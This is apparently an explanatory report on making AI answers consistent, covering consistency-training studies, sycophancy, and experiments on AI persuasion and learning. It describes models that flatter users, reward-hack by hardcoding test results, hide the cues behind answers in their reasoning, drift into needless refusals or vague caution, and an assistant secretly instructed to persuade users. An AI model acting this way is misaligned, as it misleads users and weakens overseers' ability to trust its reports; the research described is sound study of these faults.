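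Even changing only the language of a question can affect how accurate the answer is. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that the UNESCO and UCL researchers put climate questions to five of the models in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English but 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A Swahili speaker should get the same facts as an English speaker, but at these rates would get a wrong answer almost twice as often.

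### When the right answer depends on the patient

Medical advice is a harder case because the right answer often depends on the person. If a healthy adult asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, the answer is usually yes. For someone on the blood thinner warfarin, it is generally no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. These opposite answers both pass the test, since the assistant could tell both people the full rule.

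A third person takes warfarin but has read that the danger is a myth. This is an opinion about the drug and shouldn't change the answer, but in practice it might. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research that found many models give in at the first pushback in medical conversations. It also describes a study in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic when included with the question, but less so when introduced after the model had answered. A patient's risk of bleeding doesn't depend on when a document enters the chat, so this variation fails the test.

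The right answer is less clear for a fourth person, who takes warfarin and says a doctor has approved the ibuprofen. The doctor may have information the assistant lacks, but the assistant cannot check that the conversation took place or that the patient understood it. It can reasonably soften its advice, for example by suggesting that the person confirm with the doctor or a pharmacist, as long as it still says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

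Patients' values can change the advice too. Of two people with the same cancer, one may want to live as many months as possible and the other may want more time at home. An assistant may suggest different questions for them to raise with their doctors, or even lean towards different treatments, but it should give both the same survival figures. If one of them would rather not know the figures, the assistant can leave them out, but it should not offer a more hopeful number instead.

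The rule doesn't tell an assistant which details to ask about. Someone who forgets to mention warfarin will get the answer for a healthy adult, and a stored list of medicines may be months out of date. Tannenbaum excluded high-stakes medical requests, so the 44.7% figure doesn't measure how often such omissions would change medical advice. An assistant can reduce the danger by stating the conditions in its reply, such as "Usually yes, for an adult who takes no other medicines and has no stomach, heart or kidney problems." Anyone on warfarin can then see that the answer doesn't apply to them, even if a friend forwarded it.

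## Experiments in training models to answer consistently

An AI assistant should give a person on warfarin the same warning about ibuprofen whether or not they believe the danger is a myth. A company could try to train its model to do this, but ordinary training scores each answer alone, and an inconsistency shows up only when someone compares two answers.

### Scoring sets of answers

Once a model has learned from its huge collection of text, companies usually train it further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect questions *x* with good answers *y* and adjust the model's weights, θ, to maximise

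Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to answer *y* after reading question *x*, and the sum runs over all the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, each question adds its own term to the total. If a rater who hasn't followed the news sees the assistant tell Aino that Francis is pope, and another rater sees it tell Joris that Leo XIV is, both replies may get good marks.

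Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a common cause of several faults that researchers usually treat separately, including sycophancy. They propose to score related answers together, using a function φ (phi) that is high when the answers fit together. For two questions, the score is

E[ φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) ]

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are related inputs, such as two wordings of a question or the same question from two users, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the model's answers to them. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. E is the average over many draws, since the model may answer differently each time.

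Suppose a model answers "Leo XIV" to Aino 60% of the time and to Joris 80% of the time, and otherwise answers "Francis". The two answers agree with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the score is −0.44. If the model always answered "Francis" to both, it would score 0, the best possible result.

Consistency therefore can't be the only goal. One of the versions that Pres and colleagues describe adds it to the usual one, so that training maximises

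*L*(θ) + λ · E[ φ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) ]

*L*(θ) is the ordinary goal, such as the sum above, *n* is the number of related inputs, and λ (lambda) sets how much consistency counts. Choosing λ is harder than it looks, because it can change which kind of answer scores higher. For example, a model might learn to give either specific answers, which earn 0.90 on the ordinary goal but contradict each other in 20% of cases, or vague ones, which earn 0.80 and contradict each other in 2%. With λ at 0.5, the specific answers score higher, at 0.80 to 0.79. With λ at 1, the vague ones score higher, at 0.78 to 0.70.

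Without the ordinary training goal, consistency training would always favor vague answers, because a model that replies "It depends, please ask an expert" to everything is useless but never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues expect consistency training to lead to this kind of excessive caution. They suggest training for helpfulness and specific answers at the same time, or adding consistency training at the end with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

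Someone also has to decide which answers should match. In this framework, φ tests whether the inputs are related in a certain way and whether the answers are related as they should be for those inputs. To check for bias, the inputs could be the same question from users of different backgrounds, and the answers should then have the same substance. The required relation can also be a difference. A woman in Leeds and a woman in Glasgow should get different answers about the Sure Start Maternity Grant, and φ could penalise a model that gave them the same one. Pres and colleagues want users' backgrounds to make no difference only where they are irrelevant to the question.

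They anticipate the objection that this just moves the difficulty from writing good answers to writing good rules about answers. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than producing a correct one, and that a language model can do the judging. That seems right for most factual questions, but it is less convincing for medicine, where deciding whether a detail about the patient is relevant may take as much knowledge as answering.

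### Training a model to ignore a hint

An early method needs no correct answers at all. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now very old:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without any hint, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a hint in favour of a randomly chosen option, for example that the user thinks the answer is B.
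3. Train the model to give the saved reply to the version with the hint.

Because the choice is random, the hint is sometimes right, so the model learns to ignore it rather than contradict it. The researchers used 10,000 such pairs, mixed with the same number of ordinary instructions so that the model wouldn't forget how to follow them.

They then tested the model on new question sets, using the trained kind of hint and eight other cues absent from training. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they measured how often the answer changed.

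| Cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 17% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 6% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 27% |

Some of the improvement came simply from extra training. When the researchers trained a copy of the model on its own answers to prompts without hints, the average for the untrained cues fell from 43% to 38%. But this accounts for only a minority of the improvement, and it is encouraging that practice with one cue helped with others. The model remained almost as sensitive to the order of the options, and Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore.

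They also read 1,040 replies that had followed a cue. For most cues, the model never mentioned the cue in its written reasoning and only argued for the answer the prompt had suggested. An audit trail that included the reasoning would therefore not have shown why the answer changed, and an investigator would have needed to run the prompt again without the cue.

The method also helps more recent models. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They compared it with their own method, which trains the numbers inside the model instead of the words it writes.

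As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers first checked that these activations affected the model's answers. They recorded a small Gemma model's activations on a question without a hint, then copied them over its activations on the same question with a hint suggesting a wrong answer. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations from just one layer raised it only to 65%.

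Nobody can do this in normal use, because it requires knowing which part of a user's message is the hint. So the researchers trained the model to produce the clean activations by itself, by minimising the average over tokens *t* and layers *l* of

‖ *h*ₜ,ₗ(prompt with hint) − *h*⁰ₜ,ₗ(prompt without hint) ‖²

where *h*ₜ,ₗ is the list of activations in the model being trained, and *h*⁰ₜ,ₗ is the list in the model as it was before training. The bars and the square mean that they add up the squared differences between the two lists. They compare only the tokens after the hint, which both prompts share.

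The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, and neither damaged general knowledge. On the two largest Gemma models, training on the words slightly raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training on the words also worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model won't refuse it.

Irpan and colleagues see another advantage in training a model on its own answers. Existing collections of model answers go out of date because companies change their guidelines and because older models wrote worse answers. In their tests, training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than training on fresh answers for nearly every model. A company that replaces its models every few months could generate new answers each time at little cost. But the method only teaches a model to repeat the answer it already gives without a hint,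 whether or not that answer is correct.

### Rewarding agreement between wordings

Removing a hint doesn't help when two people word the same question differently. If an assistant searches before it answers, the wording can change both which documents it finds and how the model interprets them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, gives the example of customers who get different instructions depending on whether they ask how to "close" a savings account or "shut down" one.

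The study first measured how much of the disagreement between answers came from the search. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, searches with two wordings of the same question had, on average, only about a third of their documents in common. A judging model found that the answers agreed 77.8% of the time. When every wording got the same documents, agreement rose to 88.5%, so the search accounted for roughly half of the disagreement.

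The researchers then trained the model that writes the answers. For each question, they took six wordings and had the model write four replies to each. They rewarded each reply according to its average similarity to replies to the other wordings. Comparing every pair would take too long, so they compared each reply with three others picked at random. Where a correct answer was available, they added an equally weighted reward for matching it.

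For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, agreement on TriviaQA rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and the share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 56% to 77%. The second gain is expected because the training included correct answers. ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, is a better test of consistency training because the researchers rewarded only agreement. Agreement on ELI5 rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and a judging model rated 78% of the answers accurate, up from 74%. On another set with long answers, agreement rose by 6 points and accuracy fell by 2.

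The similarity measure was crude. It counted shared words and pairs of words, so, like sentence embeddings, it could easily miss a "not". The researchers chose it because training needs a huge number of comparisons, and they found that a measure based on meaning took more computation but gave comparable consistency. For medical questions, the extra computation would probably be worthwhile.

Another approach is to let the wordings vote. Suppose there are two possible answers, a model is right 70% of the time, and it answers three times independently. The majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

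0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

For a question on which the model is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 21.6%

If the company trains the model to give the majority answer and repeats the process, the first figure rises to about 88% and the second drops to about 12%. In the first round, the chance that two replies agree rises from 58% to 66% in both cases. Someone who measured only agreement would see the same increase whether the model was getting better or worse.

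In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained small models to give the same answer to a question however it was worded. They put each question into 4 to 15 templates and trained the model to give the majority answer for all of them, skipping questions where no answer appeared for more than half of the templates. Where the model was unsure or gave a different answer, they also trained it to move its probabilities closer to those for templates where it had confidently given the majority answer.

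The researchers tested the method on 11 sets of questions with a fixed list of possible answers. For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, average agreement between templates rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. The average F1 score, a measure of correctness from 0 to 100, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Training on the majority answers alone, without the second part of the method, achieved nearly as much. The model also improved on most sets of questions it had not trained on.

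The gains depended on how good the majority answers were, as the voting example suggests. Those answers were least reliable on three of the sets, including WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Training raised agreement among the model's answers on WiC from 85% to 87%, but their F1 score, already low at 11, fell to 10. Hejabi and colleagues tested only classification, so it is unclear how well voting would work for free conversation, where replies rarely fall into a few distinct groups.

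### When training makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked for this problem on purpose. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, took open models and gave each one a known fault:

- **Reward hacking:** the model cheats on its tasks, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results and doesn't solve the problem.
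- **Emergent misalignment:** training on risky financial advice makes the model give harmful replies on other subjects too.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model treats the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the reviewer was happy.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. If a user thinks that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, it agrees, although the answer is 6.

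Five smaller models with four faults and five repeats each, plus two models with 70 billion weights and a single repeat, make 108 flawed models. The researchers measured how often each one showed its fault, applied a consistency method, and measured again. They used seven methods. Two were the ones that Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues had tested. The other five have the model produce new training answers for itself:

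- Self-confidence keeps the reply to which the model gives the highest probability, out of three.
- Diverse decoding produces three replies with different ways of picking tokens, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the standard one if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
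- Self-rewarding has the model score its own reply from 0 to 5 and trains it on the reply with the score attached.

The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the smaller models showed each fault. A minus sign means the fault became rarer.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
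| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Training on words, with and without a cue | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Training on activations, with and without a cue | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers also counted how often each fault became less common. Emergent misalignment became less common in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% (the rate expected by chance), and sycophancy in only 25%.

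The large reductions in the last two rows may have occurred because the models lost the ability to cheat along with most of their other abilities. In one of the paper's breakdowns, models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU after these two methods, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the other methods.

The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues because the two studies started from different models. Irpan and colleagues used normal models, which mostly answer correctly when nobody gives them a hint, so the training spread good answers. Africa and Mani had already made their models sycophantic, so the training spread sycophancy. A model's earlier training also matters. With the five methods that produce new training answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 0.2 in the version Meta had trained to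 follow instructions. This is more reassuring for companies that apply consistency training late in the process than for those that apply it early.

Africa and Mani also prove when picking the "best" reply will amplify a fault. Let *s* be the score that a method uses for picking, such as the model's confidence, and let

η(*s*) = P(faulty | score = *s*)

be the chance that a reply with that score shows the fault. The method draws several independent replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If η rises with *s*, so that higher-scoring replies are more often faulty, the reply it keeps is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and drawing more replies can only increase the risk. If η falls as *s* rises, picking reduces the fault.

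Suppose half of a model's replies are confident and half are hesitant, and 60% of the confident ones and 20% of the hesitant ones flatter the user. Overall, 40% of its replies are flattering. If the method draws two replies and keeps the more confident one, it keeps a confident reply 75% of the time, so the reply it keeps is flattering in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of cases. With three replies, this rises to 55%.

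Before training, a company can score a sample of replies and check whether the faulty ones tend to score highest. In the experiments, however, this condition explained little. For most combinations of method and fault, the chance of a fault differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring replies. Taking a single reply often reduced reward hacking as much as choosing among several.

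The researchers think that training a model on its own replies changes its behaviour whichever replies the method picks. To check this, they trained models on one reply per question, generated by always taking the most likely token. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy barely changed. Sycophancy rose with most of the methods that pick or refine replies, so picking or refining probably contributes to the rise, though few of the direct comparisons were statistically significant.

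Their explanation for the difference between the faults is that sycophancy is more stable. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, and training for agreement strengthens whatever stays the same. This explanation fits most of the data, but in the models with 70 billion weights, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Reward hacking may be more uniform in larger models, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

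Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and retesting for faults afterwards, on a model of the size the company will release. The flaws in their models were artificial, so the size of the effects may differ in real products, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

### Rules from companies and rules from models

Since agreement can spread bad answers as well as good ones, companies also need to say what the answers should agree with. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The 2025 versions state that the facts in a reply to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it, and that the assistant should not change its position just to agree with someone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on honesty. It tells Claude not to flatter people and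 to say plainly what clear evidence shows, even if some people won't like it. Both documents let the assistant adapt its tone and explanations to the user.

In practice, the two approaches should usually lead to the same replies, but people would check them differently. OpenAI's rule about phrasing, like φ, concerns how answers relate to each other, so an outsider can find violations by asking the same question in several ways, without knowing the correct answer. An honesty rule applies to each reply separately, and checking it requires someone who knows what the evidence shows. The phrasing rule doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but OpenAI also asks for accuracy in the same document.

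A written rule is useful to readers only if the model follows it. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It answered that it would not respond to them, but when a user then asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it wrote one.

Self-CTRL trains a model so that such descriptions match its behaviour. The model states a rule for a type of request and, separately, answers a request of that type without seeing the rule. A jury of language models judges whether the answer follows the rule, and the model gets a reward if it does. Training can change the rule to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rule, or both.

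When the researchers trained only the rules, the descriptions became much more accurate. Another model used each rule to write requests that the Llama model should refuse. The Llama model refused 36% of them before the training and 92% afterwards. When the researchers trained only the behaviour, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard test fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 1% to 10%. When they trained both, 3.5% of harmful requests succeeded and the model refused 7% of harmless ones.

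In early attempts, the model often described its rule for every situation as "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so can't be used to predict what the model will do. To address this, the researchers asked for rules in a set form that had to state what the model would refuse, what it would write, and under what conditions. They also penalised needless refusals and gave the jurors different ethical outlooks, since such jurors tend to disagree over a vague rule but not over a precise one.

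In a simpler experiment, they taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own name and its own chance of heads. When they hadn't told the model a coin's bias, it produced about the right mix of heads and tails but could not state the chance of heads. After Self-CTRL, its stated chances came much closer to how often it actually produced heads, even for coins left out of this training. If that worked for ordinary questions, an assistant could tell Aino that it would name Leo XIV in only six replies out of ten, and she would know to look the answer up before quoting it to Joris.

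## Experiments comparing conversation with fixed text for readers

If Aino stops asking the assistant and looks the answer up, she replaces a conversation with a text written in advance. This may affect what she believes and how well she understands it, as well as what she can quote to Joris. To find out, researchers have randomly assigned people to chat with a model or read a fixed text. Most have measured persuasion, because a change of opinion is easy to record, and fewer have measured learning.

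### Changing minds by chat and by message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In two of the three experiments, another group instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model.

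A message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these gains as 41% and 52%, although the first is 48% when calculated from the figures they give. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. That figure covers only conversations, so we can't tell from it whether the effect of a message fades sooner.

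Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found what seems to be the opposite. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A model turned each description into a single statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. In the second of two studies, 903 believers then either had a conversation in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, read a single message from GPT-5.2 tailored to their belief, or chatted about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

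| Group | People | Average fall in belief (points) | Share who went from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One tailored message | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

The message lowered belief by 2.8 points less than the conversation did, after adjusting for how strongly people believed at the start. The 95% interval, from 5.7 points less to 0.1 points more, only just includes no difference. The message's effect was about 79% as large as the conversation's (interval 58 to 101%).

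More people dropped out of the conversations (5.1%) than abandoned the message (0.8%), perhaps because a conversation takes more effort. If everyone who left kept their old belief, the conversation's advantage shrinks to 2.2 points.

### Why the results are closer than they look

Hackenburg and colleagues call conversation substantially more persuasive than a message, while Costello and colleagues conclude that a large effect doesn't require dialogue. Both can be true, because the messages in the British experiments had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversations (6.1 points out of 9.0, and 6.9 out of 10.5). That ratio is well within the American interval of 58 to 101%, so the two teams may have measured the same modest advantage for conversation and emphasised different aspects of the result.

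*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring clearly made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 argued against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Participants received a general message, a message tailored to their background and politics, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points.

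With effects this small, a 41% advantage would be 1.0 to 1.6 points, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 to 2 points. It may therefore have missed an advantage like the one in the British experiments. But the messages did slightly better than the conversations in some comparisons, so the study does not support conversation either.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also compared human and AI partners. They assigned 200 Hebrew speakers to a human or an AI partner, and had them either read the partner's paragraphs on five policy questions or discuss the questions live on Telegram. Participants knew whether their partner was human or AI.

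| Partner | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after a live chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| Human | 21.2% | 23.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With an AI partner, the gap between reading and chatting was two answers out of 250. Each group had only 50 people, and the 99.9% interval for live chats with the AI ran from 0.8% to 37.5%, so an advantage of the size found in Britain could easily have gone undetected.

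### Tailoring, length and back-and-forth

If conversation has an advantage, it could come from fitting the arguments to the person, giving more information, or the exchange itself.

Tailoring seems to add little in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models details about the participants, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, and this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Tailoring may matter more for conspiracy theories, because a general article on the September 11 attacks might not mention the one detail that convinced a particular reader. Costello and colleagues couldn't measure its effect, because their message and their conversations both addressed the believer's own theory and nobody read a general rebuttal.

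There is stronger evidence that conversation persuades more because it conveys more information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and compared different styles of argument. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten more claims would account for GPT-4o's whole advantage in conversation, and a seven-turn conversation has room for far more claims than a 200-word text. The estimate is a correlation, but experiments on conspiracy theories support it. In Costello and colleagues' first study, with 1,290 people, belief fell by 10.9 points after an ordinary conversation and by only 3.8 when the model was told to persuade without facts or reasoning.

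More words don't necessarily help, however. When the model was told to be brief, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and belief fell by 13.8 points, which was not detectably different from the fall with the ordinary version. The brief conversations still contained about 18 factual claims, compared with 26, because the model mostly cut friendly remarks. The comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so brevity may have had a smaller effect in either direction.

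The effect of the exchange itself is the hardest to isolate, because people who chatted for longer usually also read more facts. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interviews come closest to an exchange without new information, and they were often the least persuasive of the four approaches. A cleaner test would have some people read a transcript of someone else's conversation. They would get the same facts but couldn't object or ask questions, so any difference in persuasion between them and the people who had the conversation would be due to the exchange.

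For now, the most plausible reading is that a fixed text can do most of what a conversation does if it contains the right evidence. Other people can also check a fixed text before it reaches readers, an advantage that none of these trials measured. Checking matters because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

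Having the right evidence doesn't guarantee that a fixed text will persuade as well as a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. But an advertisement differs from a chatbot's argument in content as well as format, so we learn more about advertisements from this result than about fixed text.

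### Learning from chatbots and from web pages

Conversation with an AI can correct a person's false belief without making them better at recognising other false claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in sessions spread over a month. After each judgement, GPT-4o searched the web and argued for the correct verdict for up to nine rounds. This help raised accuracy by 21% on average. Participants also judged new items alone after each session, and by the fourth week they were 15.3% less accurate on these than at the start, particularly with fakes.

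All the participants used the chatbot, so boredom could explain some of the decline, and each session had only four new items for them to judge alone. It is also unclear whether people would have learned any more from written fact checks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who has been argued out of a false belief has learned how to judge claims.

Other experiments compare chatbots with web searches. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 people. Those who learned about a topic from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who followed web links, even when both groups saw the same facts or when the summaries included links.

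Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people rated it without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found the AI group's advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings are a useful check on participants' views of their own learning, but they don't measure whether the advice was correct.

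An older and much smaller experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), fits this pattern. In it, 91 students researched nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google and then made a recommendation. The ChatGPT group found the work less mentally demanding but reasoned in less depth.

Chatbots do better on tests of whether people can tell true statements from false ones. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Each person rated true and false statements about four topics, researched two of them and rated the statements again. Research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the two groups differed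 by only 0.02 (95% interval, −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, two minutes sooner than search engine users.

In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed how much people learned. This is reassuring about sycophancy, but the sessions were short, and the models were older and had no web search. The search engine also showed no AI summaries. Most search engines now do, so it would be harder to keep the two groups apart if the experiment were repeated today.

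In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two national U.S. experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, though people who used ChatGPT understood the material somewhat better.

These results are compatible because recognising a true statement takes less understanding than advising someone else. A chatbot's summary is probably enough for a question like "Who is the Pope?", and Melumad accepts in an essay on ScienceAlert that chatbots suit quick factual questions. Chatbot summaries are weaker when people need to use what they have learned.

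Fixed text does not necessarily teach better than conversation. People who follow web links have to choose pages, compare them and combine what they find. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026) describes this extra effort as a chance to come across different views and weigh the sources, and suggests starting with a chatbot and verifying with a search engine. An encyclopedia entry, like an AI summary, does the combining for its readers. If skipping this work makes knowledge shallow, a short citable answer could have the same drawback as an AI summary, and a tutor who asks questions instead of answering them might avoid it.

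### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all the persuasion trials above, people discussed or read about a chosen subject. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this kind of influence would work.

Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only briefly and where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the normal assistant. At the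 end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert arguments shifted the result by 1 percentage point (95% interval, −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

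One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention of it. Low exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

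The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by then. If that effect faded as quickly as those of the British conversations, the 21 points would shrink to roughly 8 or 9 within a month. That would still be far more than 1 point, but the ratio of 21 to 1 exaggerates the lasting difference.

The trial is fairly good news about one kind of secret influence. It doesn't cover a model trained to persuade, a company that feeds its assistant biased sources, or a subject that users raise all the time. Participants also knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. As Velez and colleagues point out, even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

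The trial also shows how hard it would be for users to discover such influence on their own. Because the assistant argued against each person's existing view, it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. Two friends with different opinions could have used the product for eight weeks and would have had to compare their chats to learn this. People in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it. But their ratings of bias and persuasion were only about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that is detectable in an average of many hundreds of people but too small for any single user to be sure of.

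Cruder attempts are easier to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and news outlets quickly reported it.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and looking for replies that become more political. Auditors would need to save each reply, since a later model version may not reproduce it. In the trial, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, so auditors would have found this sooner by asking about jobs and money than by chatting about everyday things. If the company adjusted its arguments to each user's opinions, auditors would also need accounts that expressed different opinions. An audit trail that included the system prompt would reveal secret instructions,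 but not a bias that training had built into the model.

### What a group knows in common

All these trials measure people individually, so they can't show whether a group that relies on private chats still shares enough facts to hold a discussion.

Suppose ten facts matter to a local decision, and ten residents each learn five of them. If they all read the same page, they all learn the same five. If each instead asks an assistant that picks five facts at random, everyone still gets the same score on a test of knowledge, but any two residents share only 2.5 facts on average, and the chance that all ten share at least one is about 1%. Real assistants give different people much more similar answers than this, so the loss of shared knowledge would be smaller, but a test that scores each resident separately would not show it.

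Averages can hide changes in opinion in the same way. If an assistant lowered support for a policy by 5 points among its supporters and raised it by 5 among an equal number of opponents, average support would not change. Velez and colleagues could detect these shifts because they knew which way the assistant was pushing each person, but an ordinary opinion poll would not show them.

To study shared facts directly, researchers would have to randomly assign whole groups, such as school classes or residents' meetings. Some groups could prepare from the same page, some from private chats, and some from a chat everyone in the group could read. The researchers could record how many facts the members agreed on, how often they argued about what the facts were, and whether they could correct a mistake one member brought to the group.

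## Citing a chatbot: style rules, shared links and retired models

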